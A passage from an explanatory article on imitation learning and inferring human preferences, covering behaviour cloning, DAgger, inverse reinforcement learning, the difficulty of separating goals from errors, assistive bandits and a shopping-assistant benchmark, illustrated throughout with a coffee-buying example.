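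In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its demonstrations never included standing right next to one. More demonstrations did not help here either, while a program trained with DAgger learned to get unstuck. DAgger's gain was much smaller in a handwriting task, where the program's previous guess was only a small part of its input. Ordinary cloning read 83.6% of characters correctly and DAgger 85.5%.

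DAgger puts the extra work on the expert. A planning program can easily answer many queries, but a person has to say what she would do in a long series of situations that she would never have got into herself. Many projects have only a fixed set of recordings and no expert to ask, so it matters a good deal whether cloning is as fragile as the T² bound suggests.

### When long tasks stop being a problem

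What cloning achieves depends partly on how one trains the clone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the *logarithmic loss*, the measure of error that developers already use to train language models. If the clone gives probability p to the expert's action, the loss is log(1/p).

Adding these losses over a whole demonstration gives the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire sequence of actions. Training therefore favours the policy under which complete demonstrations are most probable. Making complete demonstrations probable is much more demanding than being right at most steps. A clone that gives probability 0.99 to each of 100 correct actions gives the whole run a probability of only 0.37.

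The proof considers an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. The clone and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run is the same whichever of them is in control. Unfamiliar situations that the clone reaches later don't affect that chance. The clone loses no reward relative to the expert in a run without a disagreement, and at most R in a run with one, where R is the largest total reward a run can bring. In the 100-step example R is 100, so if 1% of *runs* contain a disagreement, the clone loses at most 1 on average. A disagreement on 1% of *steps* doesn't guarantee this, because every run might then contain one.

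For a consistent expert, the resulting guarantee is

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, N the number of policies that the learner chooses between, and δ (delta) the probability that the guarantee fails. With 1,000 candidate policies and δ at 0.05, about 850 demonstrations are enough to come within 10% of R. T doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. The older analysis of cloning had an extra factor of T.

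Ross and Bagnell's inequality is still correct, and a clone with a 1% error rate per step can still fail completely. But Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, a reasonable number of demonstrations produces a clone far better than that.

The assumptions are substantial. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy. It must also share its parameters across steps, as language models do, instead of learning a separate rule for each step. Otherwise the number of candidate policies grows so fast with T that the penalty returns. The total reward must also stay bounded as the task gets longer, as it does when the only reward is for success at the end. The table shows how the number of demonstrations needed to reach a fixed shortfall grows with T.

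| Demonstrator and learner | Total reward stays bounded | Reward can build up at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent demonstrator, parameters shared across steps | No growth | In proportion to T |
| Consistent demonstrator, separate rule for each step | In proportion to T | In proportion to T² |
| Demonstrator who varies, parameters shared across steps | No growth | Up to T² |

The last row matters most for learning from people, who rarely do exactly the same thing every time. When the demonstrator varies, halving the shortfall can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many, even where the number needed doesn't depend on T. Where reward builds up at every step, that number can grow with T², and Foster and colleagues prove that no other method of imitation avoids this in general, even if it can query the expert. The number grows only with T if no single action makes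 much difference to the total reward.

Their experiments fit the theory. They trained clones of a simulated walking figure and of a player of an Atari game, and longer runs did not make the clones noticeably worse. In a third task, which required closing a sequence of brackets in the correct order, the clones got worse as the sequences grew longer. The researchers attribute this to the expert's network, which had to become more complex to handle longer sequences. All of the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, which guaranteed that it could represent the expert's policy, but nobody can guarantee this when the demonstrator is human.

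### When asking the expert still helps

The most likely reason cloning failed in the racing game and in *Super Mario Bros.* is that the clones could not represent their experts' behaviour. The kart's steering was a weighted sum of pixel colours, which is unlikely to capture how a person drives. The expert in *Super Mario Bros.* could read the game's internal state and simulate the future, while the clone saw only features of the screen. Foster and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to such cases, and that the effect of T can return when the learner's policies don't fit the expert.

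In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show that a learner too simple to copy its expert may still match the expert's results if it can ask the expert about situations its own actions lead to. But it must be able to represent the expert's *value function*, which is the total reward to expect after each possible action if the expert then takes over.

A value function can be much simpler than a policy. Suppose a woman alternates between two equally good brands of coffee, following a complicated private habit. A system that copies her behaviour has to reproduce the habit, while one that learns her values needs to learn only that she values the two brands equally.

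The OVI algorithm learns the policy one step at a time, using the steps already learned to reach the next set of situations and asking the expert what to do there. The learner never sees any rewards, so it doesn't know which candidate value function is correct. It therefore looks for actions that none of the candidates would score much below the expert's. The number of questions it asks depends on how many candidates there are, not on how complicated the expert's behaviour is. The guaranteed upper limit on that number is still large. It grows with the fifth power of T, and halving the permitted shortfall multiplies it by sixteen.

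Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner with only recorded demonstrations cannot do the same without stronger assumptions. In their experiments on simulated control tasks, OVI did better than cloning, DAgger and a value-based method that did not query the expert. Its lead was greatest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

Together these results show more precisely when an expert's corrections are useful. If the learner can represent the expert well, a long task alone is usually a poor reason to ask for them. They may help a great deal when it cannot, particularly if the learner uses them to estimate the value of actions. Learning values in this way already goes beyond pure copying, and the same work classes most inverse reinforcement learning as value-based.

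### Whether a copy can beat its demonstrators

All of these guarantees compare the clone with the expert, so it is natural to assume that the clone cannot outperform the expert. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that imitators are not, in general, meant to outperform their experts. A clone that reproduces the behaviour of several people in exactly the proportions found in the data cannot do better on average than the best of them, because its average reward is the average of theirs.

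A clone can outperform the people it copies if it always takes their most common action instead of reproducing their mixture of actions. Suppose three people shop for coffee. One makes the wrong choice only when the cupboard is empty, one only when it holds one bag, and one only when it holds two. In each situation, two of the three choose correctly, so a clone that takes the most common action is always right. A clone that reproduces the mixture is right two-thirds of the time, like each of the shoppers.

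In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with chess. They trained language-model-style networks on the written moves of human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The training data didn't include the board or the rules. A setting called the *temperature* controlled how the networks chose moves. At a temperature of 1, a network picks moves with the probabilities it has learned. Close to 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from.

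At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a level of around 1500. This is a big improvement in chess, and it involved no reward or search. It came mostly from a small number of positions. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0% on average, but by more than five percentage points in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play sensible moves and occasionally blunder, with different players making different mistakes.

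The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players. The researchers think this is because the players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. The researchers did find less variety in the stronger players' games, but they could measure it only in positions that occur many times, which excludes most of the middle of a game. Three networks are also a small sample on which to base a rule.

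The same effect can occur with one demonstrator. If the woman usually buys the right number of bags but slips at random one week in ten, a clone that always makes her usual choice will shop better than she does. So an imitator can beat its demonstrators by being more consistent. But Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that such a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

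Voting can also make a clone play worse. If one player in ten sees the winning move and most of the others agree on a worse one, a clone that reproduces the mixture plays the winning move a tenth of the time, while a clone that follows the majority never plays it.

### What more of the same data cannot fix

More demonstrations reduce some of imitation's failures, because random slips average out and the clone becomes a more faithful copy. Other failures remain however many demonstrations an engineer collects.

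Copying fails most clearly when the demonstrators share an error. Suppose all three shoppers mistakenly believe that coffee goes stale within a day, and so never buy any in advance. A perfect clone of them will needlessly leave the cupboard just as empty. Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not prevent this, because it covers only matching the expert, however good or bad the expert is. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis mention methods that reduce the influence of unreliable demonstrations, but these require some evidence of which demonstrations are unreliable, and shoppers who all agree provide none. Inferring preferences helps only if the model of the human allows for this kind of mistake.

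A clone also has little information about what to do in situations that the demonstrations never reach. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a severe form of this problem in games with several players. If none of the recorded experts would gain by being the only one to change strategy, the recordings contain only the positions their strategies lead to. A new opponent who plays differently can lead the game to other positions. If the clone treats every position as unrelated to the others, it has no information about what to do there, even with unlimited recordings.

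The clone can do better if it represents positions in a way that captures their relevant similarities, so that what it learned in one position carries over to others like it. It can also query the experts during play, and a method that did this clearly outperformed cloning in noughts and crosses and Connect 4.

Those are competitive games, but an assistant may create a milder version of the same difficulty by being helpful. Once it starts buying the coffee, the woman may stop checking the cupboard, and her household may drink more. The old record describes a home without an assistant, so it doesn't cover these changes. DAgger can fill such gaps if they appear while she is still answering questions, but it cannot prepare the clone for a doubling of the price next year.

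The last difficulty is that what is right for the person may be wrong for the assistant, even if the demonstrator is perfect and the record covers every situation. Osa and colleagues discuss two related problems in robotics. A robot's body may not match the demonstrator's, and a recording may include movements that the robot should not imitate, so someone has to pick out the relevant parts. But a robot with a human body and a flawless recording of the woman's morning would still wash its own face, and more recordings would only teach it to do so more accurately.

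DAgger doesn't help with this either if the engineer asks what *she* would do, because if she were at the basin with a dirty face, she would wash it. Her answer is useful only if the engineer asks what the *robot* should do, and then she is giving instructions about an assistant's job instead of demonstrating what she does herself.

A more practical solution is to copy people who already work as assistants. In supervised fine-tuning, for example, people write the answers a helpful assistant would give, and the model learns to copy them. If the recordings of good human assistants also include what each client said and did beforehand, a model trained on them can learn to treat different clients differently, and to ask questions when the assistants would have asked. It then copies the results of the assistants' inferences about what people want, along with any misjudgements they share.

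## Inferring preferences from behaviour

A model trained on recordings of good human assistants inherits their guesses about what clients want. Inverse reinforcement learning instead estimates what people want by inferring a reward function from their behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives the classic argument for this approach, which is that a reward function defines a task more succinctly and robustly than a policy does, and carries over better to new circumstances (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

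A larger version of the coffee problem supports this claim. With room for two bags and a fixed price, the shopping rule has three entries and is about as short as the cost function. If the cupboard held 20 bags and the price could take any of 50 values, the rule would need 1,050 entries, while the cost function would stay the same. If someone moved out of the household, the old rule would be useless, but a planner could compute a new one from the old cost function and the new probabilities.

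These advantages depend on finding the right reward function. To find it, a machine needs a human model, which is an assumption about how preferences lead to behaviour.

### From actions to beliefs

The earliest methods assumed that the person acts optimally and looked for the reward function under which the observed policy beat the alternatives by the widest margin (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*). But people make mistakes, so most later work assumes only that they choose better actions more often than worse ones. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes the maximum causal entropy method, which makes this weaker assumption, as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

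In the standard version, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β × Q(s, a; θ)) / [ the sum of exp(β × Q(s, a′; θ)) over all available actions a′ ]

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, and Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward that a person with preferences θ can expect after taking action a in state s. The rationality parameter β (beta) describes how reliably she picks the best action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β increases she comes closer to always choosing the best one.

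Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) justify this formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose we know only how far a person's choices fall short, on average, of the best possible reward. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the exponential model is the most random of them, so it adds the fewest further assumptions.

To see how a machine learns with this model, suppose the shop sells a dark roast and a light roast, and a bag of the one the woman prefers is worth 1 more to her than a bag of the other. With β at 2, she buys the roast she prefers with probability e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. The assistant starts by giving each roast a probability of 0.5 of being the one she prefers.

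She buys the dark roast. By Bayes' rule, the assistant compares 0.5 × 0.88 with 0.5 × 0.12, and its belief that she prefers dark rises to 0.88. After she buys a second bag of dark, it compares 0.88 × 0.88 with 0.12 × 0.12, and the belief rises to about 0.98. Each bag of dark multiplies the odds that she prefers dark by e², or about 7.4, and each bag of light divides them by the same factor, so buying one of each would return the belief to 0.5.

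Choices between things she values almost equally are much less informative. If the gap in value were 0.1 instead of 1, one purchase would move the belief only to 0.55. The model also assumes that she already knows which roast she prefers, but she may still be learning what she likes.

### When the shopper is erratic

An engineer who sets β too high makes the assistant overconfident. Suppose the engineer sets β to 2, but the woman's choices fit a β of 0.5, so she buys the roast she prefers only 62% of the time. When she buys the same roast twice in a row, the assistant becomes 98% sure that she prefers it, although two matching purchases are of the roast she prefers only 73% of the time. Even after ten purchases, there is a 13% chance that the assistant is at least 98% sure of the wrong roast.

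If β is infinite, the assistant permanently rules out her true preferences after she makes a single mistake. Setting β too low is safer, but the assistant learns more slowly. With β at 0.5, it would need to see her buy the same roast eight times in a row to become as confident as it would after two purchases with β at 2.

In this example, the assistant can learn which roast the shopper prefers from enough purchases, because she buys it more often, but it may never learn how strongly she prefers it. Suppose it must also learn the gap in value between the roasts. The model sets β times the gap equal to the logarithm of the odds that she buys her favourite, and for this shopper that logarithm is 0.5. An assistant that takes β to be 2 will conclude that the gap is 0.25, when it is really 1. If the price of her favourite then rises by an amount worth 0.5 to her, the assistant will switch to the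 other roast, although she would rather pay. More purchases at the old prices can't correct this, because a careful shopper with a weak preference can behave identically to a careless shopper with a strong one.

Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. If the shop keeps the light roast at eye level and she always takes it without looking, three purchases will make an assistant with β at 2 more than 99% sure that she prefers light, even if she prefers dark. Further purchases will make it more certain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that repeated mistakes of this kind lead to wrong conclusions under any method that treats errors as random noise.

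### Comparisons, corrections and instructions

People also reveal their preferences when they compare two options, push a robot's arm aside or say what they want. Jeon and colleagues show that a machine can interpret all of these with the same exponential formula, by treating each as a *reward-rational choice*, meaning one that is approximately rational given what the person wants. The engineer has to supply the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a robot's path across a room but not a sentence or a press of a button.

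| What the person does | What she could have done | How the machine translates it |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two paths | Pick either path | The path she picks |
| Demonstrates a path | Take any possible path | The path she takes |
| Pushes the robot | Give any other push | The robot's planned path, bent by the push |
| Switches the robot off | Leave it running | The path so far, followed by standing still |
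| Gives an instruction | Say something else | Any path that fits her words, all equally likely |

One example is a robot that has to cross a room with a rug in it. A person may care about keeping the robot off the rug, keeping the rug clean and getting the robot to its goal. If she compares two paths that both reach the goal, her answer can reveal how she feels about the rug but nothing about how much she values the goal. If she demonstrates a path instead, she gives information about both, because she reaches the goal when she could have chosen a path that missed it.

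The assistant can learn from being switched off in the same way. Suppose it is about to pay for a bag of light roast, which is worth 0.5 to the woman if she likes it and −0.5 if she doesn't, while buying nothing is worth 0. With β at 2, she will switch the assistant off 73% of the time if she dislikes light roast and 27% of the time if she likes it. An assistant that began with even odds therefore becomes 73% sure that she dislikes light roast if she switches it off, and 73% sure that she likes it if she lets the purchase go ahead.

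That second inference is sound only if she was watching. If she was in another room, she made no choice, and the belief should stay at 0.5. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when the options are implicit, the engineer has to guess what they were, and a wrong guess can make the inference worse. The same thing can happen with a demonstration, since a person who takes the long way round may not know about the short cut.

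When a person gives an instruction, the formula also accounts for what she left out. If the shop has three dark roasts and she asks for "a dark roast", the machine values her request at the average of the three. Someone who badly wanted the Italian one would have done better to name it, so the vague request is mild evidence that she doesn't mind which she gets.

Using one formula for every kind of evidence lets a machine combine all its evidence about the same preferences. But a person may answer a direct question carefully and shop carelessly, so an engineer may need a different β for each kind of evidence.

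### Many rewards for the same behaviour

Several reward functions may fit what a person does, even given a perfect human model. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell's paper begins by characterising the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Measuring the coffee problem's costs in pence instead of pounds, or adding 5 to every week's score, leaves the best shopping rule unchanged, whatever happens to prices or demand. Armstrong and Mindermann see no problem with such changes, because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same.

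The ambiguity matters when two reward functions agree in the situations a machine has observed and disagree elsewhere, as the weights of 0.5 and 1 on money did once the price of coffee doubled. More varied observations can reduce the ambiguity. When she has one week left and an empty cupboard, a bag is worth buying if her weight times the price is below 1.2. If she buys at a price of 1.5, her weight must be below 0.8, and if she also refuses at a price of 2, it must be between 0.6 and 0.8.

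If a person always acts optimally, observing her in a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity, but in practice nobody can observe her in all of them. A machine also doesn't always need to know the exact reward. OVI, the 2026 algorithm that queries an expert, can match the expert without identifying the correct value function. But an assistant that is supposed to improve on what a person does needs to know where she goes wrong.

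### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone can never provide this knowledge. They assume a machine that has a perfect model of the world and knows the person's policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. The machine has to explain this policy as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, their term for whatever process turns her preferences into actions, including its biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if the planner, applied to the reward function, produces exactly her policy.

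Far too many explanations fit her behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and still produces her policy. The table adapts their examples to the coffee problem.

| How she chooses | What she wants | What a machine serving that want would do |
|---|---|---|
| Plans well | Low spending and a well-stocked cupboard | Shop sensibly for her |
| Follows a fixed habit, whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything |
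| Takes whichever action scores best immediately | To follow her own shopping rule | Copy her |
| Plans as badly as possible | High spending and a badly stocked cupboard | Waste her money |

All four explanations predict her behaviour perfectly, so observing her further cannot show which is correct. Under the third, inverse reinforcement learning reduces to imitation, because a machine whose objective is for her to follow her own rule will follow it for her.

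Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well, doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. In every explanation that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces her policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself. The fixed-habit and copy-her explanations consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The explanation in which she plans as badly as possible is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally simple.

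The proof requires a programming language in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. The sensible explanation could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so.

They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if this part of the argument fails, simplicity gives hardly any reason to reject the explanation that reverses her preferences.

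The result also limits Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is succinct. A reward function may well be shorter than the policy, but a machine that learns from an imperfect person has to find the planner too, and the two together may be longer than the policy.

A machine needs *normative assumptions* to rule out the absurd explanations. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as rational behaviour. The exponential model contains one, because it requires β to be positive. If the woman preferred light roast and had a β of −2, she would buy dark with probability 0.88, the same as if she preferred dark and had a β of 2. The assistant can infer that she prefers dark roast only because its designer has assumed that people tend to choose what is better for them.

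### Did Kasparov want to win?

Russell has questioned whether this result matters in practice. Armstrong reports in *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* that Russell gave the example of a chess game Garry Kasparov won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Russell argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Kasparov was trying to lose and won by mistake.

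Armstrong agrees that it would be ridiculous to think Kasparov was trying to lose, but he thinks we know this from context. Armstrong has played chess against his young daughter while trying to lose without making it obvious, and sometimes he won anyway because she missed the opening he left. Kasparov's situation was different because he was a world champion playing in public with $700,000 at stake. A machine needs some prior understanding of people to see why that matters, since nothing about the physical world makes dollars more desirable than Monopoly money.

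Like Armstrong and Mindermann, Russell accepts that inferring preferences requires assumptions about people, but they differ over how much trouble those assumptions will cause. In one of Russell's examples, a machine watches a chess player make a losing move, assumes that the player is perfectly rational, and concludes that the player wanted to lose. He takes this to show that machines must account for how people actually think. Russell's reply works well against explanations that reverse a person's goals, which almost any reasonable assumption would rule out. It is less helpful where people disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people gave different answers about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

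Armstrong now suggests that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because human writing is full of judgements about what people want. He gave GPT-3, an early large language model, two prompts in which Kasparov made a slightly inferior queen move. When the opponent was Deep Blue, the model answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was his young daughter, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game, though much of this answer was already in the prompt, which said that he was trying to encourage her.

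A reader who repeated the test got similar answers from a version of the model trained with human feedback, but the original version gave a wide range of unhelpful ones. This suggests that the useful assumptions may depend partly on developers' training choices, as well as on the text the model learns from. Armstrong adds that a model may use a word such as "flourishing" correctly in text without applying it to the world as people would, especially in situations unlike any they have written about.

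### Why better prediction is not enough

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion from what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this problem wide open.

Machine learning usually progresses by making predictions more accurate, but even a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows a machine to do what she would do. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and more accurate predictions don't provide one. Christiano therefore considers the model of her errors the most important part of inverse reinforcement learning, because it determines what the machine will do differently from her.

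A woman who never buys coffee in advance might dislike a full cupboard, or she might wrongly believe that coffee goes stale within a day. An assistant should respect the dislike, but could stock up if she is only mistaken. Both explanations may predict every shopping trip equally well. Asking her would usually settle it. But Christiano's table already includes her answer to every possible question, and the assistant would still need to decide when to trust what she says about herself. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of the questions can change how people report their own values.

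What the human brain evolved to achieve would probably be a poor standard for an assistant to use, even if it seems more objective. Christiano thinks it would most likely be something like reproductive success, which no one wants an assistant to pursue on their behalf.

He does think that simple models of error are good enough for narrow tasks, where people act more or less rationally. His example is driving from one place to another, which he contrasts with designing a city or running a company. His argument therefore matters most for machines meant to make much better decisions than people across a wide range of activities, while an assistant that buys coffee can use a much cruder model.

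### What difficult decisions reveal

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) found that a person's preferences are easier to infer from decisions made when the person is unsure of the facts. For example, nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, so an official's decision to let him go reveals nothing about how the official weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials with different priorities may decide differently, so the decision can reveal those priorities.

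The main example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treatment has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and no treatment has an expected loss of q(1 − c). Treatment is the better choice when q is greater than c.

An observer can therefore find c by looking for the probability at which the doctor begins to treat. If she treats patients with a 12% risk but not those with an 8% risk, c lies between 0.08 and 0.12. A value of 0.1 would mean that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient's risk were either 0 or 1, c could be anywhere between them, however many decisions the observer saw.

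If patients near the threshold are half as common, an observer needs about twice as many decisions for the same precision. Halving the permitted error also doubles the number of decisions needed.

Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to some doctors who decide imperfectly, such as one who ignores part of a patient's record but makes the best use of the rest. If the observer knows which rules she considers, her decisions can still reveal c exactly. Under a further condition, this holds even if the observer knows only a range of possibilities for those rules.

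This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell make a normative assumption that the doctor picks the best rule among those she considers. Their analysis also covers only single decisions between two options, and generally assumes that both the doctor and the observer know the true probabilities. If she overestimates them, the observer will misread her priorities. Suppose her c is 0.1, but she believes every patient's risk is twice what it is. She will start treating patients at a true risk of 5%, and the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, when she considers it nine times as bad.

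## People whose preferences are unsettled, incomplete or in conflict

Inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games normally assume that a person has a fixed reward and acts on it, however imperfectly. The doctor in the last example has a fixed view of how bad a missed heart attack is, even if she has never put a number on it, and the shopper who usually buys dark roast has a settled preference for it. But people may not yet know what they like, may be unable to rank their options, or may want different things from one another.

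### Helping someone who is still learning

Suppose the woman has just started drinking coffee and doesn't know which roast she prefers. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how a machine could help her. A multi-armed bandit is a repeated choice between options whose payoffs a person can learn only by trying them. In the assistive version, she asks for a roast in each round, the assistant chooses the same one or a different one, and she drinks it. The assistant sees her requests but can't directly observe whether she enjoyed the coffee.

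Helping someone choose coffee would be easy if she already knew her favourite roast and only occasionally asked for another by mistake. The assistant could always buy the roast she had requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss from its wrong purchases would stay finite, however many purchases it made. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the player has to learn by trial and error, the total loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

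The same rule can do harm if she is still learning what she likes. Suppose she would enjoy 80% of bags of dark roast and 60% of bags of light, but her first bag of dark is bad. She then asks for light 90% of the time and for dark the other 10%, to see if it is better. Left alone, she would eventually discover that it is. An assistant that assumes she knows her own tastes treats the requests for dark as mistakes and buys light every time, so she never tastes dark again or changes her mind.

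Chan and colleagues prove that this rule can leave a pair stuck on the worse option forever when the person always asks for whatever has done best so far. They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, each round giving a reward of 1 or 0. They trained a neural network to assist each of several artificial learners, and another to assist someone who already knew the best option and chose it most of the time. The table shows how much each kind of help changed the learner's total reward.

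| How the simulated person chooses | Assistant trained for this learner | Assistant that assumes near-optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Best option so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might still turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
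| A nearly optimal balance of trying and exploiting | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed near-optimal choice left four of the five learners worse off than having no help. The assistant trained for the right learner helped everyone except the last, who had little to gain. Chan and colleagues attribute that learner's small loss to imperfect training. However, knowing that a person is learning is not always enough. The first learner in the table benefited only from the assistant trained for her, and every assistant trained for a different learner made her worse off.

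A better assistant for the coffee drinker would sometimes buy a roast she hasn't asked for. Chan and colleagues prove that such help works if the person requests the option with the best record more often than any other. The assistant buys each roast from time to time, at growing intervals, and otherwise buys the one she has requested most. She tries every roast often enough for her impressions to become accurate, while the average loss from these experiments falls towards zero.

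A person who learns well on her own is not necessarily easier to help. Someone who buys the same coffee again after a good bag and switches after a bad one never settles on the best roast, so her losses grow steadily. But her next request always reveals whether she liked the last bag, so an assistant that knows her rule has as much information as if it had tasted the coffee itself, and can follow the best possible strategy. In the simulations, this person and her assistant together lost 3.5 points relative to always choosing the best option, compared with 3.2 for the best learner acting alone. All the people in this study were computer programs, and how closely real people resemble any of them is an open question.

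### What a learner's choices reveal

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer about such a person's preferences without intervening. The answer depends on how she learns.

Their first assumption is that she is a *no-regret* learner, meaning her average loss per round, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks to zero. An observer can then do almost as well by predicting that her last choice is the best one. With rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. This is close to imitation and requires no knowledge of how she learns.

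An observer can't count on learning how much a person values the options she doesn't choose. Suppose she buys dark roast coffee every week. She has no regret whether light roast is worthless to her or she likes both equally. Her purchases fit both cases, so any estimate of her preferences must be badly wrong in at least one of them. This matters when the shop runs out of dark roast, because the observer can't tell whether she would want light roast instead.

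The second assumption is that she follows the exponential choice model, using her current estimates of how much she likes each roast, and that these estimates approach the true values. The observer can then infer from how often she buys each roast how much more she values one than the other. Her early purchases reflect poor estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record as it grows. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if her total error grows with the square root of time, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so its average error still shrinks.

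So she reveals more about her tastes if she still buys her less preferred roast now and then than if she stops buying it. The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens if she rarely chooses some of the options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also concede that the model doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, because her estimates in it converge on perfect accuracy.

### Preferences that form during a conversation

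The coffee drinker learns by tasting, but people also form preferences by talking to someone who knows more. If an assistant asks her whether she wants washed or natural beans, which are processed differently, she may have no answer. She might have one after tasting both or hearing the difference explained.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns this idea into a model of shoppers called CoPref. The model uses a scheme from economics to divide a product's features into three kinds. A shopper can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as the assistant asks. She first has to see examples for an *experience* feature, and she needs an explanation for a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two fabrics. The same feature may be of different kinds for different people.

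In a test of the model, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater. Nobody could state a preference about all ten features when first asked. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples, and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. This is modest evidence, because any written answer counted as a preference, whether or not the person would have stood by it in a shop.

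Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which a language model acts as a shopping assistant for clothes, films or books, with 100 simulated customers in each domain. Each customer is based on a real person's records, and the target is an item that person bought or rated highly. At the start, the customer is aware of only a few of her preferences. The assistant talks with her for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. She then picks one, using only the preferences she has formed by that point, and the pair succeeds if she picks the target.

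The best of the five language models tested succeeded 56% of the time with clothes, 46% with films and 20% with books. The stronger models had more trouble with customers' unformed preferences than with searching. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the customer's full preferences from the start, but it and the customer succeeded only 27.6% of the time when those preferences had to develop in conversation. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with customers who could answer any question, but 27.7% with those who sometimes needed examples or explanations.

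The assistants asked many questions but did little to help customers answer them. None explained technical features unprompted, although their instructions summarised the theory behind the benchmark. They showed examples, but often described them only in terms of features the customer had already mentioned. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns, and used a fifth of its questions to confirm something customers had already made clear. Customers sometimes failed to recognise the target even when it was among the five recommendations. When the researchers replaced the item descriptions GPT-4.1-mini gave during the conversation with complete ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%.

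These results suggest that an assistant should choose between asking, showing and explaining based on what the person can answer. An assistance game can represent this with a human who is only partly aware of her own preferences and an assistant that tracks what she has learned. But CoPref assumes a fixed reward, because the target item determines every preference the customer will form. A real customer might end up wanting a different coffee depending on what the assistant explained first, and then the benchmark would have no correct answer to score against.

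### Options a person cannot rank

Someone who knows all the facts may still be unable to say which of two options she prefers. Suppose a coffee drinker cares about taste and about how well the growers are treated. She gives the dark roast 9 for taste and 3 for treatment of growers, and the light roast 5 for taste and 8 for treatment. She can't say that either is better overall.

If a single number measured each coffee's value to her, the two numbers would have to be equal. Now suppose the shop improves the dark roast, so that it scores 9.5 for taste. She prefers it to the old dark roast, so its number must be higher than the old one's, and therefore higher than the light roast's. But she still can't choose between the improved dark roast and the light. Giving each coffee a single number therefore can't fit all of her judgements.

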